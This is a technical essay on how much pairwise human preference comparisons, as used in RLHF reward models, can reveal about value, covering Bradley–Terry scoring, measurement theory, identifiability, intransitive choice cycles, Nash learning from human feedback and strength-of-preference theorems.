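# What pairwise choices can and cannot reveal about the structure of human values

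## What a binary choice records, and what it means to recover a value from it

Reward learning is a way of training an AI system when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. People compare pairs of the system's outputs and pick the better one. Developers fit a scoring function to those picks, then train the system further to produce outputs that score well. For language models, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The picks are fairly cheap to collect, but each provides only a single bit of information, which of the two outputs the person chose. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have worked since the nineteenth century on versions of the question of how much such choices can establish about what a person values, and much of what they proved applies directly to reward learning.

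### From a comparison to a reward score

A binary comparison records which of two options a person chose. In RLHF the options are two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements on language-model answers. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that this was as of its last update, and recommended checking recent sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The training record holds the prompt, the two answers and the person's choice, and it would be the same whether the person knew the right name, liked the longer answer, or liked the caution.

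Developers collect comparisons because judging is easier than writing. Many people who could not write a good poem about a goldfish can tell which of two they like better. The answer options vary. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude, which runs from one answer being much better to the other being much better, with no midpoint, and a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, in the style of the public leaderboard LMArena. A comparison that does not let the person answer "equal" or "cannot say" is a forced choice. Lambert reports that in practice almost everyone reduces the graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected", so "much better" and "slightly better" are recorded the same way.

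A reward model is a learned function that gives each answer to a prompt a numerical score. Developers usually build one from a language model, replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small one that outputs a single number. To fit it they need some assumption that connects scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives the modern form from the original. Each option *i* has a strength pᵢ greater than zero, and the probability that a judge picks *i* over *j* is *i*'s share of the two strengths:

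P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Now write each strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), and divide top and bottom by exp(rᵢ):

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. A curve that turns a difference in value into a choice probability is called a link function, and the logistic curve is one example.

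Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and training adjusts the model to bring the average loss down. Suppose the model currently gives the Ramaphosa answer a 3 and the Zuma answer a 1. The person chose Ramaphosa, so the loss is 0.13. Had the person chosen Zuma, the same scores would have produced a loss of 2.13 and a much larger correction.

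Adding 100 to both scores changes neither figure, because the formula uses only the difference between them. And since the two answers in a comparison share a prompt, one could add a different constant for every prompt and still fit the data equally well. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether a 3 on one prompt is a better answer than a 2 on another, which depends on how the network happens to generalise. A similar ambiguity can arise within a single collection of items. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are unique, up to one added constant, if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. If people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the comparisons don't determine how the poems' scores relate to the code's.

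### Verdicts, probabilities and labels

The same notation often stands for different things in theorems about choice and in datasets of choices. Given two answers, A and B, a noiseless verdict is that the person ranks A above B, without error and the same way every time. A choice probability is the share of times the person would choose A if asked the same question many times. A label is the choice the person made on one occasion.

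If the probability of choosing A over B is 70%, the verdict is A on the usual reading that more than half means preferred, but about three labels in ten will still be B. The verdict alone doesn't show whether the probability was 51% or 99%. The classical ranking theorems start from verdicts and the Bradley–Terry formula describes probabilities, but developers have only labels.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, treat the choice probability as the basic object that a comparison dataset encodes, whatever process produced the data. They define it as the fraction of records for a given prompt and pair of options, A and B, in which A won. This definition doesn't specify whose probability it is. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) separates one annotator's probability of choosing an option from the average of those probabilities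 over a population. When everybody has a fixed opinion, each individual probability is 0 or 1, and the average is the share of people who choose that option.

The population figure, p, is easy to estimate given enough labels on the same pair. With m labels from independently sampled annotators, the observed share equals p on average and has variance p(1 − p)/m. At p = 0.7, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points with a hundred labels and about 14 with ten, while a single label gives an observed share of either 0% or 100%.

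Each comparison usually gets only one label. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two annotators rate the same item, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) cites this in explaining why PRISM could not be used to study annotator disagreement. HelpSteer2, another public dataset, contains aggregated scores with no annotator identities. The experiments in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) required at least two independent judgements of every response, which ruled out many open datasets. Even one of the sources that qualified had a single labeller for most of its comparisons.

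Reward models get around this by pooling labels from many comparisons. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of features that the language model extracts from the prompt and answer, and the weights are fitted by logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. A label on answers about South African presidents therefore changes weights that are also used to score answers about French ones. This lets the model estimate a choice probability for a pair that one person judged once, or that nobody judged. The estimate depends partly on the data and partly on the assumption that pairs with similar features get similar choices. In the standard model, it also depends on the assumption that all annotators share one preference mechanism.

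### What it takes for a number to measure something

A fitted score is a number, and one can assign numbers to almost anything. Representational measurement theory is the study of when such numbers capture something real about the objects, and how much of the arithmetic on the numbers also holds for the objects.

Length is the standard example. Laying two rods side by side shows which is longer, which gives an order, and placing them end to end forms a longer rod, which gives a way of combining them. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, call the objects and the observable relations among them an empirical structure, which does not yet include numbers. Suppose the rods obey certain axioms. The order is transitive (if a is at least as long as b, and b as c, then a is at least as long as c). Adding the same rod to both sides of a comparison does not reverse it. Grouping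 does not matter when one combines three rods, any two rods together are longer than either alone, and no rod is infinitely longer than another. Given these axioms and a condition on the supply of rods, one can prove that positive numbers can be assigned so that longer rods get larger numbers and the number of a combined rod is the sum of the numbers of its parts. A proof that observations obeying stated axioms can be assigned numbers of a stated form is called a representation theorem. The proof for length is based on the same idea as a ruler. One lines up copies of a small rod, counts how many it takes to match the large one, and repeats with smaller units for more precision.

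Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, distinguish two kinds of axiom. Transitivity must hold if numbers can represent the rods' lengths at all, because "at least as large as" is transitive among numbers. If rod A were longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, no such representation could exist. The condition on the supply of rods (roughly, that whenever one rod is longer than another, a third is short enough to fit in the gap) guarantees enough objects for the proof, and its failure may show only that the collection is too sparse. The same distinction applies to choices, where some observations would show that no score of the proposed form exists, while other conditions are assumed for mathematical convenience.

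A uniqueness theorem then states how the numbers can be changed and still describe the same observations. For length, only the unit can change, as when multiplying every number by 2.54 converts inches to centimetres. For temperature on an ordinary thermometer, the zero can change as well. Celsius and Fahrenheit are equally correct, and F = 9/5 × C + 32 converts one to the other. The permitted changes define the scale type.

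| Scale | Permitted changes | Example | What carries information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Mohs hardness of minerals | Order |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, add a constant | Celsius temperature | Order, ratios of differences |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | Length, mass | Order, ratios of differences, ratios |
| Absolute | None | Counts | Everything |

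The scale type determines which statements are meaningful. Open Measure, an online reference site, gives the definition from Marcus-Roberts and Roberts (1987): a statement is meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted change of scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* uses the example of an object at 60 °C, which is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, so the first number is no longer twice the second. Ratios of differences do stay the same. The rise from 30 °C to 60 °C is three times the rise from 10 °C to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit the rises are 54 and 18 degrees, which is still three times. A meaningful statement can still be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes Roberts's example, "I weigh more than the elephant", which is meaningful because it is false whether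 the weights are in kilograms or pounds. Narens and Luce, however, thought it far from clear when invariance is an adequate criterion.

Adding the same constant to every Bradley–Terry score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Scores of 2 and 1 could equally be 12 and 11, so they can't show that one answer is twice as good as another. The differences between scores stay the same, so they can show that the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D, provided the Bradley–Terry model is true and comparisons link the two pairs. This doesn't establish that a gap in score is also a gap in value, because the unit comes from the logistic curve and not from anything the person reported.

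Preferences also cannot be laid end to end as rods can; a verdict supplies only an order. In 1940 a majority on a commission of the British Association for the Advancement of Science concluded, for this sort of reason, that fundamental measurement in psychology was impossible. Narens and Luce call that report the intellectual low point of the debate. Theorists found other relations that can take the place of combining, including orderings of differences, choices between gambles, and the joint effect of two attributes on one judgement. But each requires its own kind of observation, which a set of bare verdicts does not contain.

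### When more data would not help

A quantity is identifiable from a kind of data if different values of the quantity would produce different distributions of observations. Identifiability does not depend on sample size. A coin's bias is identifiable from tosses, even though ten tosses are too few to estimate it well. No number of tosses would reveal the year stamped on the coin, so the year is not identifiable from them.

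*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three situations in which exactly half of a very large number of anonymous labels in a comparison dataset would favour answer A. In the first, every annotator is equally undecided and picks A half the time. In the second, half the annotators always pick A and the rest always pick B. In the third, nobody can say which answer is better, so each annotator, forced to choose, picks at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove that when two situations give the same label probabilities, any test that uses only the labels to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Yet a developer would want to average out the noise in the first situation, personalise in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

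Asking the same annotator the same question twice distinguishes the split world, where people never contradict themselves, from the noisy and coin-tossing worlds, where they do so half the time. Telling those two apart requires a "cannot say" button. The proof assumes that people who cannot say toss a fair coin. This is the most favorable case, because if the coin's bias were unknown, even the overall direction of preference would be in doubt.

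Attention creates the same difficulty for a single pair of answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as a default tendency plus attention multiplied by the difference in value the person would see on full reflection. If the default is zero, a difference of 0.5 under attention of 1 gives a choice probability of 62%, and so does a difference of 5 under attention of 0.1. The choice probability therefore can't distinguish a pair that is hard because the answers are close in value from one that is hard because the flaw in the worse answer is difficult to spot. The second kind arguably matters most for safety.

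### Choice, preference and value

A choice is an event, such as clicking on the second of two answers. A preference is a state of the person, who ranks one option above another whether or not anyone asks. A value is what makes an option good, and how good, by the person's own standards. Inferring a preference from a choice assumes that the person understood the question, noticed what mattered and answered accordingly. Inferring a value from a preference assumes that the ranking came from those standards and not from, say, habit. Comparison datasets contain no evidence for either assumption unless someone has collected it separately. The economist Amartya Sen questioned the step from choice to preference in 1973, as Lambert recalls. The same problem arises in labelling work, where, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), annotators judge under instructions and time pressure and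 may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

If we grant those assumptions, we might hope to recover several things. The simplest is a ranking of the options. Another is strength of preference, such as how much more the person values Ramaphosa-with-a-caveat than plain Zuma. A third is whether the value of an answer is additive, meaning a sum of separate amounts for accuracy, tone and length, or whether those qualities interact. We might also want to know whether some pairs are incomparable, with neither option better and the two not equally good, and whether preferences depend on context, such as the wording of the question or the menu (the set of options on offer). If many people supplied the labels, they may differ from one another in any of these respects. Each property can be recovered only under certain conditions, and people meet some of those conditions better than others.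 Recovering a ranking requires the fewest conditions, and both strength and additivity presuppose a ranking.

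## The ranking that consistent choices fix, and the cycles that rule one out

Suppose a person judges every pair of options in a finite set, without random error. If the judgments satisfy two axioms, completeness and transitivity, we can assign each option a number u so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when the person judges A at least as good as B. Completeness requires the person to rank every pair, either preferring one option or calling the two equally good. It is doubtful that people always do this, but we assume it for now. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

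The proof scores each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. If *a* is best, *b* and *c* are level, and *d* is worst, the scores are 4, 3, 3 and 1. If A is better than B, transitivity guarantees that A also matches or beats everything B does. A's score is higher because it also counts A itself, which B's does not. Without transitivity, the options can still be scored this way, but the scores no longer match the pairwise comparisons. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, every option scores 2, even though each pair has a clear winner.

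Counting fails when the set of options is infinite. The two axioms still guarantee a score if one can list the options as a first, a second, a third and so on, as Tversky noted in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). They don't guarantee one when attributes vary continuously. The usual counterexample is lexicographic preference, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. Take a person who judges by safety and looks at helpfulness only to break ties, and let each attribute take any value from 0 to 1. If a score u existed, then at every safety level s the most helpful option would outscore the least helpful, leaving a gap between u(s, 0) and u(s, 1). The gaps for different safety levels can't overlap, because every option at the higher level beats every option at the lower. Each gap contains a fraction, so each safety level would have a fraction of its own. But there are more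 real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so no such score exists.

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that a continuity condition excludes such cases. Roughly, if A is better than B, then anything close enough to A must also be better than B. The safety-first person violates this condition because they prefer an option with safety 0.5 and helpfulness 1 to one with safety 0.5 and helpfulness 0, but reverse that preference if the first option becomes even slightly less safe. The problem is less serious for written answers. One can list all finite strings of characters, so even a strictly safety-first ranking of them has some score, though perhaps not one that a smooth function of the answers' features could match.

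### What an order leaves open

The theorem's score is ordinal, meaning that any other score that keeps the same order represents the choices equally well. Suppose a person ranks three answers, and one analyst scores them 0, 1.5 and 2 from worst to best, while another scores them 0, 1.5 and 100. Both sets of scores put the answers in the same order, so no choice between two answers could favour one analyst over the other.

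Suppose one system always gives the middle answer, while a riskier one gives the worst or the best with equal chance. The risky system averages 1 on the first scale, below the middle answer's 1.5, and 50 on the second. If the odds were not equal, the risky system would have the higher average on the first scale only if it gave the best answer more than 75% of the time. On the second scale, it would need to do so more than 1.5% of the time.

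Reinforcement learning trains a system to raise its average score, so the choice between these scales matters. An ordinal scale supports a conclusion about averages only if the conclusion holds under every relabelling of the scores that preserves their order. This is the case when one system is at least as likely as the other to reach or exceed each level of the ranking. Neither system in the example meets this condition, because the risky one is more likely to give both the best answer and the worst.

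*Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (Barakat, 2026) finds the same difficulty among players who observe only which of two actions they would prefer, given what the others do. A common measure of how well a player has learned is regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by sticking to the best single action throughout. Suppose a player earns 1 in every round, and another action would have earned 2 in odd rounds and 0 in even ones. After any even number of rounds, regret is zero. If the 2 is changed to 100, every comparison stays the same, but regret grows by 98 every two rounds. Barakat proves that comparisons can't determine regret in general, nor can they determine coarse correlated equilibria, a kind of stable joint play defined using averages. They do determine each player's best reply to the others, because that depends only on the order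 of the payoffs. With smooth payoffs, they also reveal the direction in which a player should adjust an action, but not how steeply the payoff rises. Barakat's learning method uses only those directions.

### How one person's choices can form a cycle

Sensible rules for choosing can break transitivity. For example, a person might compare two answers on accuracy, clarity and tone, and pick the one that is better on at least two. Suppose three answers rank as follows.

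| Attribute | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and tone. The person has made no mistakes and hasn't changed their mind, but no score u can describe the choices, because it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

Two attributes are enough to produce a cycle if the person ignores small differences. Tversky describes an employer who cares mostly about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, and so chooses the more experienced candidate when IQs differ by three points or less. Suppose three candidates have IQs of 106, 109 and 112, and six, four and two years of experience, respectively. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of experience, but prefers the third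 to the first because a gap of six IQ points is too large to ignore. Tversky calls this rule a lexicographic semiorder.

### Transitivity when choices vary

Real choices are noisy, so transitivity has to be tested on choice probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time. For a finite set of options, this condition holds if and only if the options can be given scores such that A scores at least as high as B exactly when the person chooses A over B at least half the time, as Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*.

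Strong stochastic transitivity is stricter and requires P(A, C) to be at least as large as the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C). The Bradley–Terry model implies this because a larger score difference means a higher choice probability. If A scores above B and B scores above C, then A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, so it is larger than either.

A person's choices can violate the strong form and still fit a ranking. Let B be a copy of A with one typo added, and C a different answer of about the same quality. A person might choose A over B 95% of the time and B over C 50% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires them to choose A over C at least 95% of the time, but they would choose A over C only slightly more than 50% of the time, because A and B differ only by a typo. Such violations seem to be common. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*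 reports that Rieskamp and colleagues concluded there was plenty of evidence against the strong form but little against the weak form. Bradley–Terry scores can therefore misstate the probabilities even for a person whose choices fit a ranking.

### The dispute over human cycles

Tversky's experiment is the best-known attempt to produce violations of the weak form. Students chose between cards, each showing a cash prize and a disc whose black sector represented the chance of winning. Gamble *a* offered $5.00 with probability 7/24. From each gamble to the next, the prize fell by 25 cents and the probability rose by 1/24, up to gamble *e*, which offered $4.00 with probability 11/24. Tversky expected some students to overlook the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the larger difference between gambles that were far apart.

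Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and the eight who showed signs of this pattern went on to the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions they made 20 forced choices on each of the ten pairs. One student chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but chose *e* over *a* 85% of the time. The choice frequencies of six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, and Tversky's statistical test rejected it for five. In interviews afterwards, the students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

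How often the pattern appeared depended on the spacing of the gambles. When Tversky ran the preliminary test on 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, six when the steps in probability were twice as large, and eight when the steps in prize were 10 cents.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that these results don't establish intransitive preferences. In their example, a professor meets a student at whichever of three places is closest to that day's classroom. From closest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. The professor's ranking is transitive on any given day, but over a term the professor chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The arithmetic is the same as in the table of attributes, with days in place of accuracy, clarity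 and tone, and three people with those rankings would produce the same majorities.

They therefore test a different condition. Suppose that at every moment the person has some transitive ranking without ties, though not always the same one. Whenever A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C. If the first two each hold 90% of the time, they must hold together at least 80% of the time, so P(A, C) must be at least 80%. In general,

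P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

for every three options, a condition known as the triangle inequality. The professor satisfies it exactly, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 70% fails it while satisfying weak stochastic transitivity, so neither condition implies the other.

When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data, six of the eight students had choice frequencies that broke at least one triangle inequality, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students and no preliminary selection, using Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a second set of cash gambles, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, 23 had observed frequencies that satisfied every inequality, and only two, both from the same student, showed statistically significant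 violations. The test was reasonably sensitive, detecting 77% of simulated violators with randomly drawn choice probabilities, although such probabilities may break the inequalities by more than those of a person with a mild cycle would.

This defence of people's rationality doesn't help reward learning much. The professor has a ranking every day, but no single ranking matches the choice probabilities over the term. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the whole term would give the three places equal scores and predict 50% for every pair, although the true figure is 67%. The model could recover all three rankings if its inputs included the day of the week. Without that input, the weak form is the condition that matters for a single score, and the professor's choices violate it.

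In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong reference distribution, and their corrected test found a significant violation of the weak form for only one of the eight students. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, applied a more accurate method and found violations for three. They also compared several models on the data from Tversky's experiment and four later ones with the same gambles. For 41 of the 90 participants with usable data, the best-supported model implied violations of the weak form. That share is probably too high for people in general, because the experimenters had picked 13 of the 90 for signs of cycling.

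Ranyard and colleagues' most persuasive result is their prediction of who would choose in cycles. Using a pretest or a separate set of choices, they identified 29 people they expected to cycle and 31 they did not. A model that implies violations of transitivity fit best for 19 of the 29 and four of the 31. Random error would not produce that difference.

*Risky decision making* (2016) reports that recent attempts to replicate Tversky's study had not reproduced the pattern, and argues that a mixture of transitive rankings, perhaps with some errors added, could explain the original data. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011), a comment on Regenwetter and colleagues, criticises the mixture approach and contrasts it with another way of analysing the same choices. The mixture test treats every choice as a new random draw from the person's rankings. If people instead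 keep one ranking for a while and then switch, their choices are not independent, and the test's error rates may be wrong.

It seems safe to conclude only that some people choose in cycles stable enough to predict when the gambles are designed to elicit them. Tversky claimed no more than this, and wrote that the experiments did not address whether human preferences are transitive in general. Researchers still dispute how many people choose this way and whether their rankings are cyclical or merely changing. Answers from a language model differ from one another in many more ways than two-outcome gambles do, so how often people choose in cycles among gambles is a poor guide to how often they do so among answers. Cycles are also a concern when language models supply the labels in place of people. Song and colleagues gave similar gambles to 20 open models, read the choice probabilities directly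 from the models' outputs, and found substantial and systematic violations of transitivity in many of them.

### Cycles that come from noise

A comparison dataset can contain many cycles even when a true score exists. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for answers A, B and C, and each pair gets one independent label. Then A beats B 73.1% of the time, as B does C, and A beats C 88.1% of the time. There are two ways to get a cycle:

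- A beats B, B beats C, C beats A: 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119 ≈ 6.4%
- B beats A, C beats B, A beats C: 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881 ≈ 6.4%

About 13% of labelled triples form a cycle. If the three answers had equal scores, the figure would be 25%, and with scores of 4, 2 and 0 it would be about 3%. A high rate of cycles may therefore mean only that the answers have similar scores.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A beating B are exp(r_A − r_B). Multiplying the odds around a cycle cancels the scores and gives 1, so the two directions are equally likely. Cycles that favour one direction are therefore evidence against the model, however many cycles there are. With the professor's choice probabilities, independent labels would cycle one way 8/27 of the time (about 30%) and the other way 1/27 of the time (about 4%). But this test needs repeated labels on the same three pairs, which most comparison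 datasets lack, and a prompt with only two answers has no triple to check.

Counting cycles can be misleading, as the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues shows. Each student's 20 rounds of choices on a set of five gambles contained 200 triples. The two sets of choices that significantly violated the triangle inequalities contained 29 and 46 cycles. Twelve sets that passed the test had more than 29 cycles, and six of those satisfied every inequality outright.

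Response times can help separate noise from preference. Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) combine them with choice frequencies in a method that assumes no particular shape for the noise. They conclude that a substantial proportion of transitivity violations in two datasets reflect genuine preferences, and that no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices can account for these. Of the cycles where the method could establish every preference, 19% in one dataset and 14% in the other were genuine. Noise could still explain most of the cycles, but the results are hard to reconcile with the view that people never have cyclical preferences.

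### Models that keep the cycles

Some researchers respond by dropping the score. A general preference model takes two answers together and outputs the probability that a person would choose the first, without giving either answer its own score. It can represent a cycle because it treats every pair separately. But for ten answers to a prompt, an unrestricted preference model has to estimate 45 separate probabilities, while a Bradley–Terry model estimates only nine score differences. This makes the unrestricted model more sensitive to noise in the labels.

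Without a score to maximise, training needs another goal. Munos and colleagues proposed one in 2024, called Nash learning from human feedback. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), defines the goal as a policy (a rule for choosing answers, possibly at random) that no other policy beats more than half the time. The idea comes from game theory. Two copies of the system compete to produce the answer that people prefer, and training looks for a strategy that neither copy could improve on. In practice, the objective also penalises moving too far from the original model. Raheja and Pochhi motivate the method by stating that human preferences exhibit cycles, a stronger claim than the experiments on individuals support.

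The choice of training goal can matter a great deal when preferences form a cycle. Suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60%, and C over A 60%. Against an answer drawn evenly from all three, counting a comparison with itself as 50%, A wins 60% of the time, C 50% and B 40%. Bradley–Terry scores follow the same order if each pair has the same number of labels. A reward model would therefore rank A first, and training on it without a penalty would make the system produce only A, although people prefer C to A. Nash learning without the penalty would produce C two thirds of the time, and A and B one sixth each. Every answer wins exactly half the time against that mixture. A's high average comes mostly from beating B, which matters little when B is rare.

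We can also split these preferences into a part that scores explain and a part that they don't. The margins, or choice probabilities minus 50%, are 0.4 for A over B, 0.1 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A. Each option's score is its average win rate minus 50%, counting its comparison with itself as 50%, so A scores 0.1, B −0.1 and C 0. Subtracting the score differences from the margins leaves 0.2 each for A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a pure cycle.

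Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, use the size of this remainder to compare Nash learning with ordinary RLHF. When it is zero, both methods lead to the same policy. When it is small, the first step of a natural procedure for Nash learning is almost the same as RLHF with average preference as the reward. The cyclical part enters at the second step, and later steps add little.

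Koriyama and Liang also object that Nash learning is pessimistic, because it prepares the system for the worst opponent. Their alternative starts with an answer from the original model and repeatedly replaces it with another from the same model, giving extra weight to answers that people prefer to the current one. The mix of answers settles quickly when the cyclical remainder is small. With a remainder of 0.2, as in the example, each step reduces the distance to the final mix to at most a fifth of what it was. Other work from 2026 replaces the two simultaneous players with a leader and a follower, or with more than two players.

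All of these methods produce a policy, not a measure of value. In the example, Nash learning gives A one sixth of the weight. If B were not available, it would give A none, even though people's choices between A and C would not change. The weights describe how an answer fares against a particular set of alternatives. They don't rank the answers, and they can't show how good any one of them is.

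## Reading strength of preference from how often an option is chosen

Random error makes a ranking harder to find, but it may also carry information about strength of preference that a ranking lacks. Someone who never makes errors picks A over B every time, whether A is slightly better or far better, but most errors probably happen when the options are close in value. So if someone picks A over B 55% of the time and C over D 95% of the time, a natural guess is that the difference in value is larger between C and D. Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of sensation in the nineteenth century, built his scales on a similar idea, and Bradley–Terry reward models depend on it too.

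### Probabilities that put gaps in order

To state the guess exactly, write P(a, b) for the probability that a person chooses a over b in a forced choice. A strong utility is a score u for which

P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d)

for any four options. A larger gap in score then always means a higher choice probability, though the definition doesn't specify how much higher.

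Four years after his theorem on continuity, Debreu proved in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* that two axioms guarantee a strong utility. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, states them in modern notation. One is the quadruple condition:

P(a, b) ≥ P(a′, b′) exactly when P(a, a′) ≥ P(b, b′)

Suppose a, b, a′ and b′ have utilities 10, 7, 4 and 2. Then a leads b by more than a′ leads b′ (3 against 2), and a leads a′ by more than b leads b′ (6 against 5). The two comparisons always agree, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(a′) − u(b′) rearranges into u(a) − u(a′) ≥ u(b) − u(b′). Choice probabilities that violate the condition therefore rule out a strong utility.

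The other axiom is solvability. For every probability π strictly between 0 and 1,

if P(a, b) ≥ π ≥ P(a, c), then P(a, e) = π for some option e

The theorem also requires intermediate options. For example, if a person picks a over b 90% of the time and a over c 60% of the time, there must be an option that a beats exactly 75% of the time. Like the condition on the supply of rods, this ensures that there are enough objects for the proof. A strong utility can exist without this condition. In Ryan's example, the probability of choosing the option with higher utility jumps from 50% when the two are equal to more than 75% when one is even slightly ahead. But the theorem needs some extra condition, because Dana Scott showed in 1964 that the quadruple condition isn't sufficient by itself.

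Given both axioms, choice probabilities can be used to measure strength of preference. One finds options a and b with P(a, b) = 60%, then c with P(b, c) = 60%, then d with P(c, d) = 60%, and so on. Each step is the same size, so counting steps measures larger gaps. Only the zero and unit of u remain free, which makes it an interval scale. This doesn't require assuming a logistic curve, because how often an option wins when it leads by one step, two steps or ten can be read from the person's own probabilities.

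Strong stochastic transitivity is too weak to support this construction. Suppose a person compares four answers in pairs and chooses the row answer over the column answer with these probabilities.

| | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 70% | 75% | 90% |
| b | | 60% | 80% |
| c | | | 60% |

The probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For instance, P(b, d) is 80%, which is at least as large as P(b, c) and P(c, d). The answers have a clear ranking, but no strong utility exists, because no score has gaps that match the probabilities. The gap from a to b would have to be larger than the gap from c to d, since P(a, b) is 70% and P(c, d) is 60%. Adding the gap from b to c to both would make the gap from a to c larger than the gap from b to d. P(a, c) would then have to be larger than P(b, d), but P(a, c) is 75% and P(b, d) is 80%.

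In Ryan's own counterexample, the choice probability rises with the gap in score until it reaches 75%, and then stays there. Two good answers can then each beat a poor one 75% of the time, which would mean their scores are equal, even though one beats the other more than half the time, which would mean their scores differ. The same problem arises at 100%. Once the gap is large enough that a person always picks the better answer, widening it further doesn't change their choices, so some authors require the strong utility formula to hold only for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

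People's choices often violate strong stochastic transitivity. Because the quadruple condition implies strong stochastic transitivity, these violations also count against strong utility. Debreu's theorem is best read as describing what would have to be true for choice frequencies to measure strength of preference.

### What the link function adds

Developers don't have exact choice probabilities for a rich set of options, so they assume a link function to fill in much of what the missing data would have shown.

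Suppose a beats b 99% of the time, b beats c 99% of the time, and nobody has compared a with c. With a logistic link, the odds multiply, so the odds of a beating c are 99 × 99 = 9,801 to 1, and c should win about once in 10,000 comparisons. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses the normal curve instead, so a 99% win rate corresponds to a lead of 2.33 standard deviations. Two such leads add up to 4.65, and c should win fewer than two times in a million. Both models fit the observed pairs perfectly, but their predictions of how often c beats a differ by a factor of about 60.

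| Win rate of a over b, and of b over c | c beats a, logistic link | c beats a, normal link |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15.5% | 14.7% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.010% | 0.00016% |

The curves are almost indistinguishable where the two answers are chosen about equally often. They differ more where one answer nearly always wins, but it would take tens of thousands of labels on the same pair to tell which curve is right.

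The link also affects the relative sizes of the gaps. If one pair splits 75 to 25 and another 99 to 1, the second gap is 4.2 times the first on the logistic link and 3.4 times on the normal link. Any increasing link would make the second gap larger, but a claim that one preference is "four times as strong" as another depends partly on which link is used.

Careless clicks make it even harder to infer strength of preference from win rates. If a labeller follows a logistic curve but clicks at random on 2% of questions, their win rates can't go above 99%, however large the gap, so a recorded 99% could mean a gap of 8 or of 800. The random clicks would also make c beat a about once in 100 comparisons.

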